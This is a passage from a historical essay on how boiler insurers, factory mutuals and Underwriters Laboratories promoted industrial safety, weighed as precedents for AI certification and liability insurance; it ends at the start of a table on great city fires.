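Fitch was writing for people in the insurance business, so he had no reason to flatter government inspectors. He reported in 1916 that locomotive explosions, some of them on the country's main lines, had done hundreds of thousands of dollars of damage. A few years earlier the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, had begun requiring its approval of the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. Fitch saw "a noticeable decrease" in explosions in the year or two before he wrote, though that is a short period to judge by.

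The improvement appears to have lasted. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, concludes that the federal inspectors sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s. He thinks they did so partly by easing agency problems, which arise when the people doing a job don't share the interests of those they work for. For example, a railway's directors might want sound engines, while a shop foreman wanted them back on the line by morning. However, the gains came at a high cost and stagnated after 1932.

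### Britain leaves it to the owners

British factories might have had a similar law by 1870 if the private inspection bodies had not opposed it. Fairbairn founded the Manchester association partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", as Bartrip records in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill to have the Board of Trade, a government department, organize inspection of all steam boilers. Directors of one boiler insurer lobbied against it in London, and its sponsors withdrew it without a debate.

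A parliamentary committee then studied the question under a chairman who also sat on the Manchester association's committee. It decided that preventable explosions were too rare to justify compulsory inspection, which might also weaken owners' sense of responsibility. It did want to make owners whose boilers burst prove that the cause was beyond their control, but Parliament never found time for the bill. Meanwhile, the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that boilers were the other's responsibility. Trade unions took no interest until 1875, and then mainly wanted boiler attendants to be licensed.

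The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 followed a run of accidents, including one at Batley that killed sixteen people. It required notice of every explosion and let the Board of Trade hold an inquiry, but it did not provide for inspection or licences. The Act came too late to explain much of the improvement, because deaths from explosions had already fallen from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 40 in 1881, even though industry was using many more boilers by then.

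Private inspection began early enough to explain the fall in deaths, but in 1870 it covered too few boilers. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 that year, when witnesses put the national total at between 100,000 and 200,000. (The insurer founded in 1859 alone covered nearly 20,000 soon after 1870, so Hiller's estimate may be low or the business may have been growing quickly.) On these figures, inspectors covered at most a fifth of the country's boilers. If those boilers were as dangerous as the others, preventing every explosion in them would have cut explosions by no more than a fifth. Deaths fell by more than two-fifths between the 1860s and 1881, so inspection could have produced the whole fall only if it had spread much further in the 1870s.

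A witness told the committee that the owners who bought inspection tended to be safety-conscious firms that would have kept their boilers in good order anyway. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. The National's chairman knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Many customers would not stop production for an internal examination. Others took out a policy covering perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and an insurer with so little at stake sometimes did not inspect at all.

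Bartrip finds it difficult to say why deaths fell. Boilermakers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865. They also braced the flat ends of boilers better, and by the 1870s they were drilling rivet holes and riveting by machine. Doctors may have saved more of the injured, and after 1880 employers faced greater liability for injuries to their workers. Bartrip includes private inspection among the possible causes, but he also thinks the inspection bodies almost certainly delayed government action. Any estimate of how much they helped their customers should therefore also consider the explosions that an earlier law might have prevented among non-customers.

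### Brockton and the boiler code

American boilermakers, unlike British insurers, wanted a law. Their national association, to which Meier belonged, campaigned for state inspection in five different years between 1890 and 1896. It failed every time because legislators thought inspection would be hard on the owners of portable boilers at farms and oil wells. Meier found reports of 1,985 explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the towns had far more steam power. He complained that the people who most needed inspection opposed it most strongly. In 1898 the association adopted a uniform specification for boilers, but could not enforce it.

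This changed after the explosion of a boiler that Hartford had inspected. On March 20, 1905, the boiler burst at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, with about 400 people at work. The explosion brought down part of the building, broke the sprinkler pipes and started a fire that killed many of the people trapped in the wreckage. Insurers had covered and inspected the boiler since it was built in 1891. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), Hartford's inspector had examined the inside of the boiler in December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe. It then stood idle until the day before the explosion.

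The inspector probably could not have found the fault. The boiler had lap joints, in which overlapping plates are riveted together. A crack can start on the hidden face between the plates and run far along the joint before it reaches a visible surface. Five boiler experts (two state inspectors and three insurers' inspectors) testified at the inquest that no known test would have revealed such a crack. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and laid the moral blame on whoever had invented the lap-joint boiler.

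Insurers already knew of the danger. In the 1890s American Machinist had printed an insurer's explanation of the explosion that killed the Hartford inspector Patrick Shields. The insurer blamed a crack hidden in a lap joint, and said it had found several similar cases and that inspection could not discover such cracks. Large lap-joint boilers were common and most of them never failed, so an insurer that refused to cover them would have lost customers to its rivals or left the owners with no inspection at all. But a state could forbid manufacturers to build any more of them, whoever the insurer was.

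A second boiler exploded in December 1906 at Lynn, also in Massachusetts. According to *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (2012), a post on a railway history forum, the public was so alarmed that the governor brought up boiler safety in his annual address. In 1907 Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules with authority over boiler construction. Boilermakers who sold across state lines now faced possibly different rules in every state, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a model code, published in 1915. The code required the lengthwise joints of large boilers to be butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips.

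The society could not enforce its code, so the states did. California's Industrial Accident Commission, in its *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders*, reprinted the code in full and added a yearly inspection, inside and out. The people who worked on the orders included a boilermaker, trade unionists and a representative of an insurer, the Fidelity and Casualty Company. In 1957, the Maine Legislature considered a bill, *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels*, to require the state's board to follow the code as closely as it could.

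### Insurers' inspectors under state law

The states needed inspectors to enforce these rules, and the insurers already employed hundreds. Massachusetts still uses them. Either state staff or an insurer's inspectors may examine a boiler there, under the Massachusetts General Court's *Persons authorized to inspect boilers*. The insurer's inspector must hold a state certificate of competency and a commission from the National Board, a body of boiler inspectors, according to draft rules by the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules (2017). If the boiler passes, the insurer sends its findings to the state, which issues the boiler's certificate and sets the maximum pressure, under the General Court's *Insurer's certificate of inspection*. Insurers also have one of the five seats on the board that writes the rules.

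This arrangement dealt with the main weakness of voluntary inspection. In 1870, a British insurer could only refuse to cover a bad boiler, and did not have to tell anyone. The General Court's *Massachusetts General Laws* include a section on reporting cancelled and refused insurance, so the state can learn which boilers insurers have rejected. An owner without insurance must have a state inspection instead. The state gets inspectors whose employer will lose money if they pass a bad boiler, and owners still pay for them through their premiums.

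### Dividing the credit

By a rough comparison, the boilers Hartford insured were safer than the American average. Meier counted 2,142 reported explosions in eleven years, or about 195 a year. Hartford's boilers exploded at a rate of 0.01 percent a year. At that rate, the United States would have needed nearly two million boilers to produce 195 explosions a year, and it surely had far fewer. Hartford's rate was also low compared with Britain's. Marten's count and the 1870 estimates of the number of British boilers give about three to six explosions per 10,000 boilers a year, against one per 10,000 for Hartford a generation later.

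But 93 percent of Meier's explosions happened in rural areas, and Hartford's inspectors found it slow and expensive to reach scattered boilers. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between town factories with trained engineers and sawmills without them. Nobody seems to have compared boilers run under similar conditions.

The timing of the other causes helps somewhat in separating their effects from those of insurers. Better steel and construction fit the British decline after 1870 well, and they protected insured and uninsured boilers alike. Electric motors, which let a factory buy power instead of raising its own steam, came too late to explain any of the nineteenth-century improvement. Fitch wrote in 1916 that electricity had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. It may account for part of what happened afterwards. The best evidence for the effect of federal law comes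 from steamboats after 1852 and locomotives after 1911, because insurers inspected few of those boilers.

For factory boilers after 1907, the effects of law and insurance can hardly be separated, even in principle, because the same inspector worked for the insurer and enforced the state's rules. Those rules also drew on what insurers had learned from explosions such as the one at Brockton. The best evidence that insurers improved safety on their own is the boilers Hartford condemned before 1907, but most American explosions happened to owners who had never bought a policy.

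## Factory mutuals and the spread of the automatic sprinkler

Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile manufacturer, built a woollen mill in 1822 that was much harder to burn than most. The profile *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* describes its heavy beams and thick plank floors, which burn more slowly than the usual light joists and thin boards. A fire wall enclosed the picker room, where machines loosened the raw fibre and mill fires often started. Allen asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused. According to Small State Big History, insurers ignored a mill's own losses and dangers, so the owners of safer mills helped to pay for fires elsewhere. Hagley, a library of business history, reports that rates were rising for every mill in 1835. That year Allen and other owners of well-protected mills formed the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company to insure one another.

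This was adverse selection, except that the careful owners left together and started a pool of their own instead of going without insurance.

### Inside a mutual

Edward Atkinson arranged the insurance for seven mill companies before he became president of a later mutual, the Boston Manufacturers, in 1878. *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) gives the fullest account of the system, though he was hardly a neutral witness.

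The early mutuals charged three-quarters of what stock companies (insurers owned by shareholders) charged to insure the same property. In 1850 and 1851, the Boston company wrote $3,320,560 of insurance and collected $33,320 in premiums, or 1 percent. It would insure a single mill for up to $30,000, so one total loss could have used up nine-tenths of those premiums. Members therefore signed notes promising up to five times their premium in an emergency, and the mutuals divided the larger mills among themselves. None of the mutuals had to call on the notes between 1850 and 1900. Each year, a mutual returned to its members any premiums left after losses and expenses.

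For most of that time the presidents or secretaries inspected each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before its policy ran out. Atkinson replaced this with quarterly inspections, and the mutuals shared the cost. In his first two years he also cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that he could not bring up to standard. New members made up the difference, so the total stayed at about $43 million to $45 million.

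In 1879 Atkinson sorted the company's losses since 1850 into ten classes of property. Losses had taken more than 60 percent of the premiums in one class and only 10 percent in another. He raised rates and demanded more protection where losses were heavy. But only three classes had enough mills to establish a rule. In the rest, one large fire could distort the average for years, and Atkinson thought that a president who went by the statistics alone would fail. He and the chief inspector, William Whiting, once separately graded every insured property from one to five. They differed by two points on one property and by one point on fewer than ten. This shows that they applied the same standard, though after years of working together they could also have shared the same mistakes.

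Atkinson wanted to be as sure of the owner as of the building. Two or three members tried to claim more than they had lost. The mutuals paid them the true amount and, when their policies expired, told them they could not remain members. Atkinson knew of no member in fifty years who had burned a mill for the insurance money.

### Why mills burned

When Atkinson tabulated the causes of past fires, broken lanterns stood out. He could not find a safe lantern in any of the mills, so the company helped a manufacturer design one, which took five years. The company had no large loss from a faulty lantern afterwards.

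Another fire began at an overheated shaft bearing and jumped from loom to loom down a room 200 feet long. Atkinson had the lubricating oil tested and found that at 140 degrees Fahrenheit, which heavy bearings often reached, it lost 24 percent of its weight or volume to evaporation in ten hours. The vapour had carried the flames. He told the makers of such oils that he would warn every member against using them. When they threatened to sue, he invited them to go ahead, because he wanted to publish the facts. Within a year the dangerous oil was off the market. He had also compared 55 similar mills and found that they spent between 68 cents and $2.58 on oil per thousand pounds of cloth. Several members told him that over the next two years they saved more on oil than their insurance cost.

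The mutuals weighed what a rule would cost their members against what it would save in claims. Only one variety of soft coal had never caught fire by itself in members' yards. If the mutuals had required it, its owners would have had a monopoly, and members would have paid far more for coal than they could lose in coal fires. With their members' agreement, the mutuals instead excluded coal lost to spontaneous combustion from cover and continued to insure the buildings around it.

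Most fires did little damage. Of the Boston company's 1,927 fires in fifty years, about 130 caused losses of $5,000 or more, and these accounted for 82 percent of what it paid. Its losses therefore depended mainly on whether a person or a device put out a small fire before it grew large.

### The automatic sprinkler

From about 1852, some New England mills had perforated pipes along their ceilings. When a fire broke out, somebody had to open a valve, which sent water over the whole floor. Dana (1919), in *Automatic Sprinkler Protection*, describes several failures. At a mill in Fall River, Massachusetts, in 1877, workers opened the valve but got no water because another valve behind it was shut. The fire cost $398,000. At a second Fall River mill, in 1884, the fire reached the tower that held the valves before anyone could open them.

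Henry Parmelee, who owned a piano factory in New Haven, Connecticut, objected to his insurance premiums after the great fires in Chicago and Boston, and looked for protection that would earn him a lower rate. By 1875 he had a simple device, a small nozzle covered by a brass cap. Solder held the cap on until it melted at about 160 degrees, and then the water pressure pushed the cap off. Each nozzle, or head, opened separately, so the water fell where the fire was, and nobody had to be there to turn it on.

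Parmelee's head was slow to open because the water in the pipe touched the solder joint and kept it cool. In 1882 Frederick Grinnell, whose company had been installing Parmelee's heads, introduced one that held the solder away from the water.

Mill owners could not easily judge between the rival designs. In 1884 C. J. H. Woodbury, an inspector for the Boston company, tested nineteen types of sprinkler head for the mutuals. To measure their speed, he put them under a large box and blew in steam. Grinnell's head opened in 15 seconds on average and Parmelee's in 52, while the slowest took 85. Woodbury also measured how much pressure the heads could stand and how evenly they spread the water. In 1886 he lit fires of wood shavings under another group of heads. Grinnell's opened in about a minute and the slowest in more than seven. One made by Charles Buell stuck in three trials out of five, yet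 a Buell head, possibly a different model, was on the mutuals' approved list that year. John Freeman, an engineer the mutuals hired in 1886, worked out how large the pipes must be to give every head enough water, according to FM Approvals, the modern successor to the mutuals' laboratory.

Many owners feared that sprinklers would leak on their goods. In 1885 the mutuals wrote to mills that had sprinklers and received 224 replies. The mills reported 63 leaks, of which 43 had done no damage and 20 only slight damage.

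In 1884 Woodbury concluded, wrongly, that time was unlikely to impair the heads. He also found that lead was the only material that had worked for the valve discs of the faster types. But lead is soft, and after many years under pressure the discs stuck to their seats. By Dana's time, insurers had condemned all of Grinnell's early metal-disc heads, which had served well for twenty to thirty years. A test lasting a few minutes could not have revealed this fault, and an owner looking at an old head would not have seen it.

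### Who gained from a sprinkler

Mills were growing larger and taller, and their machines faster. Atkinson believed that the mutual system would break down without a better defence against fire, and in 1880 he told the other managers that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance, "cost what it might". Some of them were sceptical and two flatly opposed him. More than half of the installation was done in ten years, and all of it in twenty.

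He put the average cost at 3 cents per square foot of floor, or about 1 percent of the property's value. Dana's figure of $3 to $4 a head is consistent with this, since each head covered about 100 square feet. Sprinklers for a $200,000 mill would have cost about $2,000.

The Boston company's losses over fifty years averaged 16.5 cents a year for each $100 insured. Atkinson expected full sprinkler protection to cut this to 10 cents or less. For the $200,000 mill, that would save $130 a year, so the sprinklers would pay for themselves in about fifteen years. The saving for an unprotected mill was probably larger, because the fifty-year average includes two decades in which many members already had sprinklers. An owner also avoided losing business after a fire, which Atkinson thought often did more harm than the property damage.

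Even so, an owner acting alone had little to gain through the mutual. If 100 such mills shared their losses equally and one installed sprinklers, the $130 would be split among all the members, and the owner who had paid $2,000 would get back only $1.30 a year. If all 100 installed them, each would get back $130. Because members share the gain from prevention as well as the losses, each does best if the others pay for the prevention. A mutual therefore needs inspections and the threat of expulsion as much as any other insurer does.

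The threat was serious. In 1878 the Boston company collected about 85 cents per $100 insured, or $1,700 on a $200,000 mill. Average losses would have taken $330 of this. If expenses took another fifth of the premium, the owner would have got back about $1,030 at the end of the year. For many years stock companies insured part of the largest mills at the same rate as the mutuals but returned nothing. An owner who moved to a stock company on those terms to avoid installing sprinklers would have lost that $1,030 every year, so staying would have repaid the $2,000 cost of sprinklers in about two years. A mill that also needed new pumps, pipes and hydrants might have spent $5,000 in all and recovered it in about five years.

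The mutuals sometimes gave an owner time to install sprinklers. They renewed one mill's insurance on condition that it extend its sprinklers to the weaving and engine rooms, and the Boston company took a smaller share of the risk than usual until the work was finished. Six weeks before the work was due to be completed, a fire started in the engine room and destroyed the mill, causing the largest single loss the mutuals had ever suffered.

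Their records suggest that sprinklers worked very well. From 1877 to 1887, according to Dana, the average fire cost $1,081 with sprinklers (205 fires) and $17,613 without them (759 fires). But the first group included only fires that began in a room with sprinklers. The mutuals had at first wanted sprinklers mainly in rooms full of loose fibre, where small fires may have been common anyway, and the first owners to install them were probably more careful than the rest. The sixteenfold difference must therefore exaggerate their effect. Still, Woodbury counted 131 mill fires by 1884 in which sprinklers had operated, and knew of no failure.

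### The stock companies follow

The stock insurers were slow to take up the sprinkler. In 1875 a committee of their National Board of Fire Underwriters praised an automatic extinguisher that "cannot go to sleep or make blunders", but all except a few companies did nothing about it for ten years. In 1886 their rating body in New England created a committee to approve devices and set rates for protected factories. According to AXA XL's *Celebrating 125 years of preventing losses*, eleven of the larger stock companies formed the Factory Insurance Association in 1890, with its own inspectors, because the mutuals were offering the best factories rates they could not match.

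The mutuals' advantage came partly from low expenses, since they employed no agents or brokers and paid no commissions. By Atkinson's figures, fire insurers in the United States paid out 60 percent of their premiums for losses in 1882 and spent more than the remaining 40 percent on expenses.

Dana, who managed an inspection bureau in Boston, gave the mutuals' officers and laboratory much of the credit for developing the sprinkler. But he thought it spread mainly because insurers gave a discount for installing it. The discount let an owner who had never belonged to a mutual recover the cost of installation through lower premiums, without persuading other owners to do the same.

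Trout, who favours a mutual for AI developers, says that whether insurance reduces harm depends partly on the type of insurer. The history of the factory mutuals supports him in that they acted before the stock companies. But the stock companies copied their methods within about ten years of Atkinson's decision, which suggests that competition could spread prevention once someone had shown it was profitable. The mutuals' low losses are not a fair test of ownership, because the mutuals chose which mills to insure. A fair test would compare similar mills under both kinds of insurer.

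### The buildings left outside

In 1900 the factory mutuals insured about $1 billion of property, which Atkinson put at only 4 percent of the country's insured fire risks. He did not think the system could safely cover crowded city districts, where an owner might have no control over a dangerous neighbour. An older city mutual, Charleston's Friendly Society, was founded in 1735 and closed after a major fire in 1741, as Baranoff relates. Benjamin Franklin's fire mutual in Philadelphia, founded in 1752, did better, and Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging people to build in brick.

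The mutuals could sometimes improve a bad class of building instead of refusing to insure it. Paper mills had lost far more than other members, partly because of the long hollow roofs over their machines. The mutuals raised their rates and in 1887 organized a separate company for them, so that paper manufacturers could sit on its board and learn how to build safely. Over the next ten years or so, no paper mill cost the Boston company more than $5,000 in a single fire.

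Other owners did not get this help. Atkinson stopped insuring one large property as soon as he could. Some of its buildings were eight or nine storeys high and had old-fashioned roofs. The worst building burned down soon after he dropped the property, and the loss does not appear in the mutual's accounts.

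## Underwriters Laboratories: testing products on insurers' behalf

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition, which Chicago was to host the next year. Its halls had miles of new electric wiring and facades of plaster and jute, a coarse fibre that burns easily. Wiring was a harder problem for these insurers than sprinklers had been for the factory mutuals, which knew their members and could expel one who ignored an engineer's advice. Ordinary fire insurers covered buildings all over a city, and the owners bought wire, switches and lamps from any seller. An inspector could see whether an electrician had installed a wire properly, but not whether its rubber insulation was sound.

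The insurers' associations in Chicago brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for fire insurers in Boston. He had already urged his employers to test electrical goods before they went on sale, but they had turned him down. His inspections helped persuade the insurers to cover the fair, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair ran without a major electrical fire. There were smaller electrical fires, and a fire in the cold storage building killed twelve firemen, but investigators blamed those deaths on the design of a smokestack.

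In 1894 Merrill founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above the stables of a fire insurance patrol station. Local insurers' associations and some electrical manufacturers backed it. The original equipment cost about $350, according to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), whose copyright the laboratory held. The first report concerned an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed water and could not serve as an insulator. In 1895 he and a few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The stock insurers' National Board of Fire Underwriters began to contribute, and in 1901 the bureau became Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.

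### From a sample to a label

The laboratory drew up its standards with the manufacturers' help. Merrill began by asking them how they tested their own goods and what minimum standard they considered fair, and regular conferences with each industry followed. By the early 1920s the laboratory had written requirements for more than seventy kinds of device, and anyone could buy a copy for a dollar. The requirements for rubber-covered wire ran to ninety pages.

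A manufacturer applied by sending in a description of the product, and the laboratory replied with the number of samples it wanted. Its engineers then tried to make the samples fail. Engineers now call this a type test, because it judges a design rather than each item sold. One machine turned switches on and off 6,000 times within hours, equal to about sixteen years of nightly use. For a new kind of product, the engineers had to invent the tests. To test a hot-air hand dryer, they tied down its foot switch to simulate a bucket left on it, and put marbles in the nozzle, as a mischievous boy might. The manufacturer changed the design as a result.

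In 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half of the products passed. Manufacturers had to pay either way. The laboratory took pride in not acting as a consultant to manufacturers whose products failed, but Brearley says that hundreds of products owed much of their success to criticism from its engineers before the formal test. That advice probably made the products safer, but it also meant that engineers sometimes judged improvements they had suggested.

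The engineers could not approve a product on their own. They sent their report to a council of outside experts, who came from insurance organizations and from federal, state and city governments and voted by post. A rule excluded officials with a personal interest in the decision. If the council agreed, the laboratory added the product to a published list. If a product failed, only its manufacturer received the reasons. This secrecy made it less risky to submit a product, but buyers could not tell whether an unlisted product had failed or had never been submitted.

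Merrill thought testing a sample was nearly useless unless someone also checked what the factory went on to make. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which he called reliance on sample tests a fallacy, unfair to both maker and user. By then, 60 percent of the laboratory's work took place outside its buildings. Its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary. For some industries, they also collected goods that had been in use for months or years and tested them again. Retesting could reveal slow deterioration, such as the sticking valve discs that Woodbury's short tests of sprinklers had missed.

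The label dates from 1906. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* links it to a 1903 fire that killed 602 people. The theatre's extinguishers were tubes of baking soda that did nothing to stop the flames, and Merrill apparently concluded that buyers needed a way to recognize equipment that worked.

To use the label, a manufacturer had to let an engineer visit the factory and an inspector check the first lot of goods against a handbook written for that product. Further inspections followed, some unannounced. The laboratory also bought samples from shops and took others from buildings. A manufacturer whose goods fell below the standard lost the right to the label. The laboratory sometimes allowed time for repairs first. If a lightning rod installation failed inspection, for example, the manufacturer had thirty days to correct it and paid for the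 second visit.

Brearley describes a manufacturer who used the label service at twelve plants and considered the inspections superfluous because his own rules were stricter. The laboratory's inspectors found that some of the plants were ignoring his rules and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Fixing everything took three years. Brearley presents this as a success for the label, and the manufacturer was certainly better off knowing about the problems. But it also shows that a factory could have the label service and still be badly run for some time.

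### Number 14 wire and a ten-cent toaster

No. 14 rubber-covered copper wire was among the most common products the laboratory tested. Manufacturers mixed natural rubber with other substances, so the covering's composition varied widely, and a bad mixture could look just like a good one. If the covering failed, current could escape and start a fire.

The wire failed if the copper had the wrong diameter or lay off-centre, or if the rubber was less than three sixty-fourths of an inch thick. It also failed if the cotton braid around the rubber was too thin, loosely woven or poorly saturated, or if the wire could not withstand reasonable bending. Engineers stretched the rubber until it snapped, analysed its chemical composition and measured how much current leaked from the wire under water. At the factory, an inspector put many coils into a steel tank of water and applied 1,500 volts to all of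 them at once. Any crack would let current through and make the water bubble violently. This rarely happened because the manufacturers ran similar tests before the inspector arrived.

The manufacturers took five years to accept a higher standard for the wire. Schulte (2011), in *Fire Protection History-Part 49*, reprints the May 1912 speech in which George Babb, president of the National Board, announced the agreement. The makers of fire hose were still arguing, and one had gone to court.

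The toaster was a simpler case. It had a metal frame, a few wires to hold the bread and an exposed heating ribbon, and its makers hoped to sell it for ten cents. The engineers set it on a pine board and put a square of asbestos where the bread would go. Flames surrounded the toaster within six minutes. During 25 minutes of tests, the heat destroyed about two inches of insulation on the supply wires, so the bare strands could touch the frame and shock the user.

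### Why manufacturers submitted

The pressure on manufacturers to get their products labelled came mainly from people who had to approve an installation. Few householders could judge insulation, and many had never heard of the laboratory. An owner wanted insurance at the best rate, so the electrical contractor had to follow the National Electrical Code, the wiring rules issued by the National Board. City and insurers' inspectors checked the work, but they lacked the time and equipment to test materials, so they looked for the laboratory's label. Contractors therefore wanted labelled goods, and wholesalers preferred to stock them.

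At an auction in Brooklyn in 1922, a case of electrical receptacles sold for $10 a hundred after the auctioneer assured dealers that they were approved. The buyer complained after finding that they were not on the laboratory's list, and when the auctioneer offered them again, the highest bid was $4. Distrust of the auctioneer may explain some of the difference, but Brearley's witness described most of the bidders as the cheapest kind of dealer, and even they would pay much more for listed goods.

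Better manufacturers also had reason to support the label because it hurt competitors who sold inferior goods at lower prices. The same effect could make it a barrier to competition. In December 1911 the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, a maker of fire hose, sued the National Board for damaging its business and acting as a monopoly in restraint of trade. By the following May a judge had struck out some of its allegations but let others stand. The complaint was at least plausible, because the insurers who paid for the laboratory's buildings also decided which buildings to insure and issued the wiring rules.

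By 1922 manufacturers were using 50 million labels a month, as many as in the whole of 1915. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), no general law required manufacturers to meet the laboratory's standards, and none does today. But legally binding codes came to require that certain products, such as sprinklers, be certified by an approved body like Underwriters Laboratories.

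### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

Manufacturers were paying for tests well before the insurers withdrew. Babb said in his 1912 speech that the National Board had paid for the buildings and plant and received no rent or dividends. Manufacturers paid their share of the running costs for each product tested. The laboratory's 1901 charter allowed it to contract with them. Merrill complained about press notices that credited the Board with large annual contributions, though he praised it for giving about $250,000 in all.

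The laboratory and the National Board separated their finances in 1917. C. F. Shallcross of the Board worried that the Board would be drawn into more lawsuits like the one over hose, and Merrill wanted outsiders to see the laboratory as independent of the insurers. After the split, manufacturers' fees supported the testing.

Insurers still had a good deal of influence. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired the laboratory's board from 1921 to 1938, and insurers' representatives still sat on the councils that approved products. The National Board and the factory mutuals also took part in the laboratory's largest research project, which tested 106 building columns by fire between 1917 and 1919.

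By the late 1990s, Underwriters Laboratories was a nonprofit with $351.5 million in yearly sales, funded by client fees, according to the company profile *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Trout and colleagues confirm that insurers no longer fund it. It has since become three organizations. UL Solutions, which does the commercial testing, listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, so it now has to satisfy shareholders as well as clients.

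### Whether the standards changed with the payer

There is no clear sign that the laboratory's tests became easier after 1917, as they should have if manufacturers' fees had corrupted it. In 1955 Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* described a test in which engineers ran an electric iron for 500 hours and dropped it during the run. The article also explained that the label concerned safety, so an approved radio would not necessarily work better than any other. But a few demanding tests cannot show that standards were as strict as before. The pass rate of about one-half comes from 1916, just before the split, and means little without a later figure for comparison.

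A more recent case suggests that the laboratory could still impose new costs on the firms that paid it. In 1996 it issued a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut off the current when they detect dangerous sparking, and the National Electrical Code began to require them in 1999. Engineers at the federal consumer safety agency estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27 percent. They count this as evidence that such standards save lives. The timing is consistent with that, but old houses kept their wiring for years, and other improvements in appliances and buildings could have produced part of the decline. The rule also created a market for the devices' manufacturers, so it was not against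 the whole industry's interests.

The clearest documented harm dates from the period when insurers were paying for the buildings. By Underwriters Laboratories' own account, its work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The material resisted fire, as Merrill had found in 1894, but people who inhaled its fibres while mining, manufacturing or removing it could die of the resulting diseases. According to the authorised history, asbestos also saved many lives. A fire insurer gained from every building that did not burn and paid nothing when a worker developed lung disease years later, so insurers' funding gave the laboratory no reason to look for this danger.

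### Two readings of the precedent

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that governments would license and developers would usually choose and pay. Critics object that a developer will choose the most lenient one. Supporters reply that manufacturers have paid Underwriters Laboratories for a century and people still trust its mark.

The law professor Gabriel Weil disputes this use of the example. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who paid for its mistakes when an approved product burned down an insured building. He thinks payment by manufacturers works today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so buyers want a safe one and manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. Much of the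 danger from advanced AI falls on strangers instead. If an AI system attacked a company's computers, for example, the company might have had no dealings with the developer or the user. Weil expects verifiers chosen by developers to behave like the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judged the risk would lose money by getting it wrong.

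The laboratory's early finances support Weil's account of who controlled it but complicate his account of who paid for it. Insurers had power over the laboratory while it built its reputation, but manufacturers were already paying for its tests. It could take manufacturers' fees and remain strict because insurers owned the buildings, sat on the councils and bore the cost of fires.

His explanation of why the system works today is less convincing for the early years. The contractor who bought No. 14 wire did not usually live in the house, and a fire could spread to neighbours who had no part in the purchase. Judging by Brearley's account, the demand for safe wire came largely from inspectors who would not accept anything else. If so, a paid certifier can protect third parties, provided that someone acting for them, whether an insurer or a city, has the power to refuse uncertified products.

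The supporters' reading also has good evidence. The laboratory charged the same whether a product passed or failed, applied published standards to all competitors and let outsiders vote on the results. When a grateful manufacturer gave four engineers thousand-dollar watches, the engineers handed them to Merrill, who made the manufacturer take them back. That story comes from the laboratory's own book. Fees could still create a subtler temptation to approve products, because only those that passed brought in continuing income from factory inspections. But half the products tested in 1916 failed, so paying for a test was far from enough to win approval.

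Manufacturers also had little opportunity to shop for an easier examiner in the early years. Engineers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta had all been testing generators for acetylene, a gas used for lighting, and their reports began to conflict. The National Board responded by concentrating the work in Chicago. The proposals Weil criticizes would instead have several verifiers compete for developers' business. The laboratory's record is therefore good evidence that a paid certifier with few rivals can stay honest, but much weaker evidence about certifiers that a client can easily replace.

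Trout and colleagues also regard the laboratory as a model for AI, although they warn that AI products change much faster than electrical ones. Trout's employer sells certification to its own AI standard, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the warning counts against his case. Manufacturers had to consult the laboratory before changing a labelled product, even to improve it. This made sense for wire, which could stay the same for years after a month of testing. A developer that revises its AI system every few weeks would have to either wait for the certifier or sell a version the certifier had not tested.

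## Fire codes, town grading and the great city fires

The fire that swept Chicago on October 9 and 10, 1871, bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business there. The historian Baranoff estimates that policyholders recovered about 40 percent of what the companies owed them. Boiler insurers could treat most explosions as separate accidents, and the factory mutuals stayed out of crowded city districts. Ordinary fire insurers did their business in those districts, where one burning building could ignite the next. After the great fires, they first tried to raise their prices together and later tried to make cities safer through electrical rules, building codes and grades for whole towns.

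### Who paid for four fires

Insurers had known since at least 1835 that one large fire could ruin many of them. That year, a fire in New York's business district ruined 23 of the city's 26 fire insurance companies. The survivors and their successors appointed agents in distant cities to spread their risks. By the 1880s a company rarely covered more than $10,000 on one property, or even within one city block, and twenty or more companies might share the insurance on a large commercial building.

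| Fire | Insured loss | Insurers that failed | Share of claims paid |
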